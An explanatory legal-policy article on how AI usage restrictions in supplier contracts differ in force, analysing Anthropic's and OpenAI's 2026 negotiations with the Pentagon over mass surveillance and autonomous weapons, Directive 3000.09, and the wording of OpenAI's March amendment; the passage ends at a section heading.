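# Why AI usage restrictions with the same wording can differ in force

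## What an AI usage restriction is and how the question arose

An AI usage restriction is a written term that forbids or limits certain uses of an AI system. The company that provides the model (the supplier) offers or negotiates the term, and the person or organization that uses the model under the contract (the customer) agrees to respect it. Such terms are common in technology contracts. *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026) gives examples such as limits on the countries or industries in which a customer may use a product, and on its use by children.

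Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not let the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department broke with Anthropic on 27 February 2026 and reached an agreement the same day with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Yet OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had "the same two red lines, plus a third", which banned high-stakes automated decisions.

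A red line, in this usage, is a use that a company has publicly said it will not support. It binds a customer only to the extent that a contract term or technical measure implements it. OpenAI accepted a clause that lets the Pentagon use its system "for all lawful purposes", while Anthropic had refused such a clause unless it included two exceptions. The difference matters beyond these two companies because there are no binding international rules on AI. Chatham House argues that contract negotiations now settle the most consequential questions about how governments may use AI.

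### Four places a restriction can sit

AI usage restrictions are most visible in the supplier's general usage policy, a published list of forbidden uses. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. Among other things, it forbids tracking people without their consent, including by analysing data already collected. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved. They also refer to OpenAI's principles for national security work, which rule out mass domestic surveillance.

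Both companies allow themselves exceptions. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with a government customer if it judges them adequate, and OpenAI may exempt a particular partner for a particular use. An outsider therefore cannot learn from the published list what a given agency may do. The lists also change often, and OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries since February 2021. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" use until 2024, as Biddle (2026) recalls in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, and Google dropped its ban on surveillance and weapons uses in 2025, so pre-2025 surveys of usage policies are out of date.

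A large customer can negotiate its own contract, with terms that are looser than the general policy on most subjects but keep a few firm bans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes Anthropic's separate usage policy for Pentagon work. As of January 2026, that policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

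When a supplier gives a customer the model itself to run on the customer's own machines, the restriction is in the model licence. A licence is permission to use something the supplier owns, so a customer who exceeds its scope may infringe the supplier's intellectual property as well as break a promise. But the supplier has no service it could suspend. The Pentagon published a guide to intellectual property strategy for AI programmes in August 2025, and Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) traces tensions with AI developers over ownership and scope of use to the last quarter of 2025.

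The remaining place is the safety stack, the technical layer of trained refusals, filters and monitoring that a supplier runs around a model. It operates whether or not the customer has promised anything. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Those refusals did not depend on a breach of contract, and under Anthropic's policy, running into a block does not in itself indicate a violation.

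Conversely, a customer may break a term that no filter enforces. The court found that the restrictions on Pentagon work were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. By contrast, OpenAI stresses in its account of its own agreement that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and runs the models in the cloud.

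### How a usage policy becomes binding

A published policy is only an announcement until a contract incorporates it. Contracts usually do this by reference, which means they name another document and make its contents part of the agreement without reprinting them. OpenAI's *Education Terms* use the words "hereby incorporated by reference into these Terms". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) achieve the same effect with a statement that the terms "include" the policy.

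Under an older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which "refer to and incorporate" the usage policies, the customer promises not to use the service in a way that violates those policies and not to let its own users do so. OpenAI may suspend access or end the agreement for "repeated or material" violations, so a single minor breach would not be enough. OpenAI's agreement for purchases through the US government's pre-approved supply schedule bars any use that violates "applicable laws or OpenAI Policies", so the policies also bind federal agencies that buy this way.

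Incorporating a usage policy into a contract has two side effects. First, the policy can change after the customer signs. Anthropic states that it will update its policy as technology and risks develop, and whether a new version binds an existing customer depends on the contract's terms on changes. Second, when the model reaches users through an intermediary, the supplier may have a promise from the integrator (the contractor that builds the model into the system it sells) but none from the final user. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require business customers on its workplace plans to tell their users that the policy applies to them. The Pentagon used Claude through partner platforms, and the court describes those partners as the ones who agreed to Anthropic's Pentagon policy.

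### An example from hiring

Civilian contracts raise the same problem. Suppose an employer has a model rank several hundred job applicants, and a recruiter approves all the rejections at once after a quick look at the list. OpenAI's policy forbids automating high-stakes actions in employment "without human review". The employer can argue that the recruiter's quick look was a review, because the policy sets no standard of thoroughness.

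Anthropic's policy is stricter and requires a person with the training or experience to evaluate the output to "meaningfully review" the recommendation before the employer acts on it. That person must have the authority to change the recommendation, and the employer must tell applicants that it used AI. Approving recommendations in a batch probably would not meet the review requirement, though lawyers could still disagree about what "meaningfully" means. The requirement covers decisions to advance a candidate as well as to reject one. It does not apply when an employer has the model apply a fixed rule, such as a required professional licence, without judging the individual.

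An employer would have quite different duties under the two companies' texts, although a journalist could fairly write that both companies require human review of AI hiring decisions.

### From July 2025 to April 2026

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement", a type of US government agreement outside the ordinary procurement rules. It said its "strict usage policies" were among the things that made Claude suitable for national security work. The District Court found that the Pentagon did not treat the restrictions as a security problem at that stage and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

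In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the customer use the system for every lawful purpose. The clause would also have covered the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who handled the talks. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the clause into all the department's AI contracts.

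Hegseth met Anthropic's representatives on 24 February and gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He told them that if they did not, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's other partners. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its models without the restrictions.

Amodei refused on 26 February. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he defended the two exceptions on different grounds. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current AI systems are too unreliable for them, and he allowed that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. His objection to mass domestic surveillance concerned the law itself, since the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web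 browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. An any-lawful-use clause would have permitted that practice.

The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI. Their talks had begun only two days earlier, on Wednesday, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts* by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI announced the deal on 28 February and published some of its language, which combined the any-lawful-use clause with limits that refer largely to existing law.

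Critics quickly compared this language with what Anthropic had wanted. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* reported that Anthropic had asked for an explicit ban on collecting Americans' public information in bulk, and that the Pentagon had refused. OpenAI's text restricted only the monitoring of "private information". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Anthropic "may have wanted more operational control than we did". He also admitted he was worried about a later dispute with the Pentagon over what is legal.

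On 2 March OpenAI announced additional contract language, worked out with the Pentagon, that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and explicitly mentions commercially acquired personal information. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. The Pentagon had accepted some written limit on purchased data within days of rejecting Anthropic's version. How much that limit forbids is open to argument, but the sequence makes it hard to attribute the break to contract wording alone. Axios also reported open hostility towards Amodei among officials, although a senior Pentagon official insisted that the dispute "was never personal" and had always been about "all lawful purposes".

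Google followed in April. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relayed a report that the Pentagon could use Google's models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed the agreement through its own source and noted reports that the terms were more permissive than OpenAI's. Google still said it was committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

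The evidence for these agreements is uneven. OpenAI chose which passages of its contract to publish. The terms of Anthropic's Pentagon policy come from a court's summary of undisputed facts, and Google's come from unnamed sources. Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a freedom of information lawsuit, but many are heavily redacted. The government blacked out every word of the "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February.

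Knowing that a supplier bans "mass domestic surveillance" is not enough to tell how strong the ban is. It may or may not cover surveillance that the law allows, and the parties may disagree about what "mass" and "surveillance" mean. One party may have the right to decide, within any limits set by contract law, or the dispute may go to a court or an arbitrator, whose power to stop the use can vary. The supplier may be able to detect and block a forbidden use, or may never learn of it. A later change of policy, a government order or the threat of losing the customer may also stop the ban from applying at all.

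## Bans that stand on their own and bans that depend on the law

A per se ban applies to every use it describes, lawful or not, while a legality-conditioned ban applies only where a law, regulation or official policy already forbids the use. A company can announce either one as "no mass domestic surveillance", and the announcement rarely shows which one the contract contains.

Let R be all the uses that fit the named description, and let L be all the uses that no law, regulation or official policy forbids. A per se ban forbids all of R, while a legality-conditioned ban forbids only the uses in R that fall outside L (in set notation, R \ L), which the customer already had no right to do. The two bans therefore differ by R ∩ L, the lawful uses that fit the description.

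The two kinds of ban differ more when more of the acts they cover are legal. Credit card fraud is always illegal, so a ban on it forbids the same acts whether or not the ban depends on the law. Where few legal rules exist, nearly all the covered acts are legal, so a ban that applies only to illegal acts forbids almost nothing.

In February 2026 the Pentagon was insisting on a clause that permitted any lawful use, while Anthropic was willing to permit all lawful uses except two named ones. Both sides described the disagreement in much the same way. Amodei wrote that where mass surveillance is legal, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI. Under Secretary Michael complained, in a memo that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes, of terms that "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law".

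### An example with purchased location data

Suppose a US agency, without a warrant, buys a year of phone location records on two million Americans from a data broker, a company that gathers and sells personal data. The records come from ordinary phone apps. The agency uses a model to work out where each person lives and works, and whom they regularly meet.

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said that US authorities may lawfully buy such data and that no law restricts AI analysis of it, even if the result is in effect mass surveillance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, comes to the same view with one reservation, which is that the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Carpenter v. United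 States* protects certain kinds of phone location data. *Carpenter* concerned records that investigators had demanded from phone companies, so lawyers can argue about whether it also covers data that an agency buys; the table assumes that it does not.

| What the agency does | Lawful? | Per se ban on mass domestic surveillance | Legality-conditioned ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys records on two million Americans and has a model analyse them | Yes, on the assumption above | Forbidden | Allowed |
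| Intercepts the calls of two million Americans without legal authority | No | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Tracks one suspected spy under a court order | Yes | Allowed, because it is not mass surveillance | Allowed |

The two bans differ only on purchased records, which is also the case AI has changed most. An agency could always buy more records than its staff could read, and Astral Codex Ten identifies scale and cost as the strongest past disincentive to this kind of surveillance. A model removes that obstacle. In the post's example, it could read every message in a large database and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. Purchased records can therefore become far more important without any change in the law.

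### The wording of Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits

The two bans that Anthropic kept cover "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", in the words the District Court quotes. Amodei called them "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons", the second meaning weapons that choose and attack their targets with no human involved. None of these phrases refers to the law or to Pentagon policy, so both bans are per se bans on their face. They are also fairly narrow. Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work and partially autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine, so both of these uses fall outside R.

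Shortly before the deadline, the Pentagon sent Anthropic new contract language. According to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026), Anthropic said the new language "made virtually no progress" on preventing either use. That complaint would fit an offer of bans that depend on the law, but without the draft this is a guess.

OpenAI published at least part of its wording on 28 February. The published language opens with the any-lawful-use clause, and the sentence continues with "applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) read the weapons passage phrase by phrase. They treat "applicable law" as a repetition of "lawful", and "operational requirements" as whatever the Pentagon's operations require. The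 protocols are harder to dismiss, since a protocol could exclude a use that the law allows, but Howard and Versweyveld answer that no established protocols exist for this technology and that the Pentagon could probably set them itself.

Under the weapons clause, the Pentagon will not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI's public red line is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", without any condition. The company therefore announced a ban that stands on its own but published one that depends on the law. If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not stop the Pentagon from having the model direct it.

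The clause treats other high-stakes decisions the same way, covering those that "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities". The matching red line gives "social credit" systems, which score people on their behaviour, as an example. An automated scoring system would always cross the red line, but would breach the clause only if an existing rule required a human to approve the scores.

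The contract then cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and says that any AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. Howard and Versweyveld think this sentence only describes existing policy and creates no duty under the contract. They may dismiss it too quickly, because courts usually try to give every sentence of a contract some effect, and "must" is the ordinary word for a duty. But even if the sentence binds the Pentagon, it only requires tests and does not forbid any weapon that passes them.

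The surveillance passage begins with a list of authorities that the Pentagon must follow when it handles "private information" for intelligence purposes:

- the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches;
- the National Security Act of 1947, the basic statute of the US intelligence system;
- the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which regulates surveillance for foreign intelligence;
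- Executive Order 12333, the president's general order on intelligence activities;
- Pentagon directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose".

All of these apply to the Pentagon with or without OpenAI's contract, and some permit a good deal. Executive Order 12333, for example, lets agencies collect communications abroad, including Americans' data picked up incidentally. For that reason, Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, wrote that the agreement "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance", as Nolan reports.

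The clause against "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" comes closest to a free-standing ban. But it ends with the awkward phrase "as consistent with these authorities", which seems to tie it to the same list. On that reading, the clause permits monitoring that complies with the listed authorities, because such monitoring is not "unconstrained". Without those five words, the clause would be a per se ban, though on a narrower subject than mass domestic surveillance. The last restriction is on domestic law enforcement, "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The Posse Comitatus Act limits the use of the armed forces to enforce domestic law. Because the restriction exempts everything the law permits, it forbids only uses that are already illegal.

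The agency in the example could go ahead under this text, because its purchase and analysis comply with every authority listed. The amendment of 2 March, which mentions commercially acquired data, is meant to change that. OpenAI staff also pointed to a limit on who could use the system. Nolan reports that Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, told a colleague that the contract did not cover intelligence work under Title 50. That part of the US Code governs the CIA and most of the National Security Agency's work, while Title 10 governs the military. Jain replied that such a limit narrows the problem but does not solve it, because an organization working under Title 10 can also analyse bought data.

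OpenAI disputes the premise that some mass domestic surveillance is lawful. It wrote that the Pentagon "considers mass domestic surveillance illegal", and that the contract explicitly excluded it from lawful use. If no such surveillance is lawful, OpenAI's ban would forbid as much as Anthropic's. However, the language published on 28 February contains no sentence declaring mass domestic surveillance unlawful. Jain's account of bought data also suggests that some of it is lawful, unless the Pentagon defines the term more narrowly than Amodei does.

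### What Directive 3000.09 requires and leaves open

For weapons, the size of the overlap depends mostly on one document. Astral Codex Ten's guest post reports no known statute specifically on autonomous weapons, only Pentagon policy. The main policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, better known as Directive 3000.09, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version.

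The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. This includes systems that a human supervises and can override, so the category is wider than Amodei's "fully autonomous weapons". A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A semi-autonomous weapon may still use AI to find, identify and rank possible targets and to time the shot, as long as the operator chooses the target.

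Designers must build both types so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", which the US government has called "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons and situations, as Astral Codex Ten notes. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version did not change that. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the update, told reporters that the directive "continues to require" designs that allow appropriate human judgment, according to Breaking Defense.

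The published text does not settle whether the directive triggers OpenAI's weapons clause. The clause applies where policy "requires human control", a phrase the directive does not contain. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the directive's standard, human judgment, is weaker, and that a commander meets it by deciding when and where to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets. If so, the directive never triggers the clause. OpenAI could answer that judgment over the use of force is a kind of control, and that the parties must have had the directive in mind because they cite it in the next sentence.

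The directive is firmer on procedure. Every system must pass verification, validation and realistic tests, including tests against adversaries who take countermeasures. Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the Pentagon makes them available for operational use. At the later stage, the officials check, for instance, that operators have clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

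Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous systems;
- operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles;
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (jamming, for example) against objects.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for other weapons. The waiver provision does not mention the separate testing rules.

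The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, which leaves a large gap in its coverage of language models. A model that reads intelligence reports and proposes targets is arguably not a weapon system, and if an officer picks from its list, the weapon that fires may be only semi-autonomous. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* favours treating a "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system itself, and argues that this would need a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions, but also considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

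It is hard to tell how much the senior review restrains the Pentagon in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Asked about this in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. But CSIS calls the process "incredibly rigorous", and Lawfare reports that some department leaders treated it as a de facto barrier to developing autonomous systems. The review may have deterred programmes from applying, or the exemptions may have covered everything the Pentagon wanted to build.

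In either case, the directive sets conditions for autonomous weapons but does not prohibit them. The directive permits a weapon that meets those conditions or gets a waiver. Anthropic's ban would still keep Claude out of that weapon if it were fully autonomous, but OpenAI's clause would apply only if another rule required human control.

### Frozen and moving references

L also changes whenever a legislature amends a statute or an agency rewrites a policy. A contract can refer to a rule as it stood on a fixed date (a frozen reference) or to the rule with all its later amendments (a moving reference).

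L₀ is the set of uses that were lawful at signing, and Lₜ is the set that are lawful on the day of use. A legality-conditioned ban with a frozen reference forbids the part of R outside L₀, and one with a moving reference forbids the part outside Lₜ. The two bans are identical on the day of signing. If the government later loosens the rules, the newly lawful uses stay forbidden under the frozen reference but become available under the moving one. If it tightens the rules, the customer has to obey the new law either way, but only the moving reference makes a violation a breach of contract as well.

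OpenAI claims to have a frozen reference. It wrote that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. According to Howard and Versweyveld, Mulligan wrote on X that by "applicable law" the company meant "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed". This would be a real protection, but it would not remove the existing overlap. If the agency's purchase of location data was lawful on the day of signing, it is in L₀, and a frozen ban permits it indefinitely.

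The published text gives the claim little support. Only "DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)" has a date that identifies a particular version. The years in the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 are part of the statutes' names, and Congress has amended both many times. Executive Order 12333 appears without a date, and a president can amend it. The other references are to "applicable law", "applicable DoD directives" or what "Department policy requires", and lawyers ordinarily read such phrases to include later changes.

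Even the dated reference to Directive 3000.09 may have little effect. Under the general rule on incorporation by reference, a contract incorporates another document's contents only if it clearly identifies the document and shows that the parties meant to make those contents a term. Mentioning the document as background is not enough. If the parties incorporate a dated version, later revisions normally do not apply unless they agree otherwise. The citation identifies the directive well, but the sentence around it repeats only the testing requirement. The most natural favourable reading is that the Pentagon promised to test AI in weapons as the 2023 version requires. The published passages do not mention the standard of appropriate human judgment or the senior review, so it would be a stretch to say that the dated citation also fixes those requirements in their 2023 form.

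Howard and Versweyveld go further and argue from Supreme Court precedent that "lawful purposes" must mean lawful at the time of performance. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a railroad had given an injured couple free lifetime passes, Congress later banned free passes, and the Court refused to enforce the promise. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised savings banks favourable accounting treatment, which Congress then abolished. The banks' contracts required compliance with "all applicable statutes", which Howard and Versweyveld say the Court read to include future statutes. They also point to "freezing clauses", found mainly in international investment agreements, which expressly state that only the law at the date of signing governs. Such clauses would be unnecessary if "applicable law" already meant the law at signing.

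The point about ordinary meaning is convincing, but the precedents do not show that a frozen usage restriction is impossible. In *Mottley*, a new law made the promised act illegal. OpenAI worries about the reverse, that a new policy will permit what the old one forbade, and the Pentagon could keep to the stricter standard without breaking any law. In *Winstar*, Congress was free to change the rules, but the United States was still liable for breaking its promise to the banks.

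Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a freezing clause would hold against the government, because of the sovereign acts doctrine. Under that doctrine, the government is not liable for the effects of its public and general acts on its own contracts. But the doctrine matters most when a public act prevents the government from performing, and a looser weapons policy would not do that, so a clearly worded freezing clause might have worked. OpenAI has not published one, though the unpublished parts of the contract could contain it. Mulligan's account of what OpenAI intended would help mainly if the Pentagon shared that intention or knew of it, and OpenAI's announcement does not quote the Pentagon on this.

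A ban tied to whatever a rule currently says is especially weak when the customer writes the rule. The Pentagon can change Directive 3000.09 with only its own leadership's approval, whereas the government needs Congress to change FISA. Howard and Versweyveld quote Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who observed that the department "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants".

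In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Secretary to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. Trump also rescinded the previous national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance, so any limit that existed only in those documents ceased to be "applicable" policy. His memorandum has its own surveillance ban, but it prohibits national security bodies only from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", so what it forbids depends on the law.

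A revision could weaken or strengthen the safeguards. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn that a hasty update might weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" already implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. But the same article reports that a Senate panel approved rules on autonomous weapons. If Congress passed a statute requiring human control, OpenAI's weapons clause would become stricter without renegotiation, a benefit that would be lost if the clause referred to the law as of a fixed date.

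Suppose instead that a new directive no longer required realistic testing for small armed drones. If OpenAI's contract follows the directive as it changes, the contract would let the Pentagon put OpenAI's model in such a drone without that testing. The Pentagon would still have to run the tests in the 2023 version if the contract is fixed to that version. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons would stay the same either way, because it does not mention the directive.

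### The case for a legality-conditioned ban

A ban that forbids only what is already illegal can still be useful, because it makes breaking the law a breach of contract as well. People who believe that an agency has broken surveillance law often cannot get a court to hear them. Astral Codex Ten notes that courts have largely denied standing (the right to bring a case) to people who wanted to test the president's claimed powers over foreign intelligence surveillance. A supplier has its own remedy through its contract. OpenAI says that it could terminate its agreement if the government violated the terms. The any-lawful-use clause may already make unlawful use a breach, since it permits only lawful use, but a specific ban makes the breach easier to argue. The supplier would still need someone with the authority to decide that the use was unlawful.

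Such a clause also records what the parties believed the law to be. Astral Codex Ten describes how lawyers in George W. Bush's Justice Department claimed an inherent presidential power to collect phone and internet records in bulk without warrants. An official who revived that theory would have to explain why the Pentagon had signed a contract that lists FISA and the Fourth Amendment as limits. The list would not stop the official, and the Bush-era claim shows how far a government's lawyers can stretch the word "lawful". But the supplier could more easily notice the change of position and object to it.

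OpenAI and the Pentagon both stress the democratic argument that elected bodies should decide what the military may do, and that a software company should not add laws of its own. Hegseth put it crudely, writing that the decision belonged to the president and the people, "not unelected tech executives". Amodei accepts part of this argument, agreeing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The argument has some force for surveillance, because Congress wrote FISA and courts interpret the Fourth Amendment. It is much weaker for autonomous weapons, where the main rule is a Pentagon directive. A ban that depends on the law therefore leaves the Pentagon, as the customer, to write the main rule that is supposed to limit its own conduct.

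The parties can agree quickly on a ban that depends on the law. OpenAI and the Pentagon needed about two days, while Anthropic had been negotiating since the autumn. The Pentagon gives up nothing it may lawfully do, and its staff do not have to learn separate prohibitions for each supplier. For the supplier, a modest clause may be better than no contract. According to the District Court, Hegseth told Anthropic at the meeting on 24 February that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

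## Undefined words and qualifiers

The reach of a ban also depends on the words that describe the forbidden use. An undefined word can usually be read narrowly, so that the ban forbids little, or broadly, so that it forbids more. In the notation above, these words determine the size of R. A qualifier such as "intentionally" or "as appropriate" removes some uses from R.

### The amendment of 2 March 2026

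OpenAI's amendment has only two sentences, and lawyers have questioned nearly every phrase. The first begins "Consistent with applicable laws", names the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA, and forbids anyone to use the system "intentionally" for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The second begins "For the avoidance of doubt" and states that "the Department understands" the ban to cover "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI presents this as an explicit commitment that nobody will use its tools for domestic surveillance, but the published text defines none of the key words.

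| Phrase | Narrow reading of the ban | Broad reading of the ban | A use that falls between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Consistent with applicable laws" | It covers only surveillance that those laws forbid | It covers all domestic surveillance, and the phrase merely notes that this fits existing law | An agency lawfully buys location records on two million Americans and has a model map their movements |
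| "intentionally" | Watching Americans must be the purpose | It is enough that the user knows it will happen | A model searches a foreign suspect's messages and also profiles the Americans who wrote to that suspect |
| "domestic surveillance" | Intercepting communications | Watching people in the United States by any means | A model combines federal and commercial databases into files on private citizens |
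| "deliberate tracking" | Following a chosen person over time | Any purposeful attempt to find out where people have been | A single search for every phone near a certain mosque on a certain day |
| "the Department understands" | A record of the Pentagon's opinion in March 2026 | An agreed statement of what the ban means | A later Pentagon lawyer withdraws the opinion, and an agency starts analysing bought data |

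The opening phrase matters most because it determines whether the ban adds anything to the law. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), who teaches government procurement law, writes that the phrase, read alone, could either make the ban conditional or simply reinforce it. Tillipman thinks the rest of the published text favours the first reading, since OpenAI's limits refer throughout to authorities that the Pentagon interprets. EFF, a digital rights group, objects that the government has long interpreted "applicable law" loosely enough to permit mass surveillance.

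The amendment's second sentence suggests that the ban covers some lawful tracking too. Much tracking through bought data is lawful, so a ban on only the illegal kind would forbid little. But the Pentagon can reply that the amendment, unlike OpenAI's red line, does not contain the word "mass". If the ban is unconditional, military investigators could not use the system to watch a single American officer suspected of spying, even with a court order. The Pentagon probably did not mean to give up that ability, and the opening phrase is the most obvious basis for an exception.

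The word "intentionally" raises a long-standing problem. An agency that intercepts a foreigner's messages also obtains the messages of Americans who write to that person. Officials call this collection incidental because the Americans were not the target, even if the agency knew it would get their messages. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) describes a Senate hearing in March 2013 at which James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, denied that the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans. He added, "Not wittingly." Documents that Edward Snowden leaked a few months later showed that the NSA routinely collected such data.

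The qualifier "intentionally" also makes a breach harder to prove. US law commonly ranks states of mind from purpose through knowledge and recklessness down to negligence. According to the head of a law firm, whose informal opinion the AI researcher Jeremy Howard passed on and thezvi reproduces, courts often place "intentionally" between purpose and knowledge, so careless surveillance would not be a breach. Tillipman warns that the word "may swallow the prohibition", because compliance could depend on how the Pentagon describes a task rather than on what it produces. Tillipman proposes defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or requiring procedures that control such results when they appear.

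A qualifier about intent is hard to avoid. Without one, an analyst might break the contract whenever a model found an American's name in a foreign document. But because the amendment bans only intentional surveillance, it does not cover one of Anthropic's original concerns. The District Court quotes Anthropic's worry that its model could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

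"The Department understands" is an unusual way to write a promise, since "this limitation prohibits" would have been shorter and clearer. According to the opinion Howard passed on, the phrase has only a little value, as evidence of a shared understanding. "U.S. persons" is also less clear than it looks, because the amendment cites both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. FISA's definition covers citizens and permanent residents but not, for example, an engineer on a temporary work visa, whom the Fourth Amendment may well protect.

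### Carson's hostile reading

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, tested the amendment by reading it as an "evil" general counsel of the department would. He began with "surveillance", which he described as a term of art in FISA for acquiring the contents of communications with a device. Intelligence agencies, he said, do not regard analyzing purchased data as surveillance. Such a lawyer can therefore argue that a clause citing FISA uses the word in the same sense, and that running purchased location data through a model is data analysis rather than surveillance.

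"Tracking" and "monitoring" were harder for Carson's lawyer to interpret, because Carson did not recall that either was a term of art. The lawyer answers that both words imply persistence, and that tracking also requires following a particular person. On that reading, an analyst could ask the model who had visited a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York, as long as the search named nobody and did not continue over time. The lawyer would also argue that "the Department understands" must be weaker than a plain prohibition, because otherwise the parties would have written one.

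Carson asked whether the Pentagon would really read the text this way and answered "maybe." He thought the amendment would be an improvement if the Pentagon applied it in good faith, because it would place a new limit on analyzing commercial data about Americans. Charlie Bullock of LawAI also called it a significant improvement on the issue of surveillance, but pointed out that it does not address autonomous weapons.

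Within days Carson was much harsher and told The Intercept that the language was "no guardrail at all". He is not neutral, since he co-founded a super PAC (a type of US political spending group) that Anthropic partly funds. That is a reason to be careful with his predictions about the Pentagon, but readers can check his points about the wording against the text.

### The quarrel over "as appropriate"

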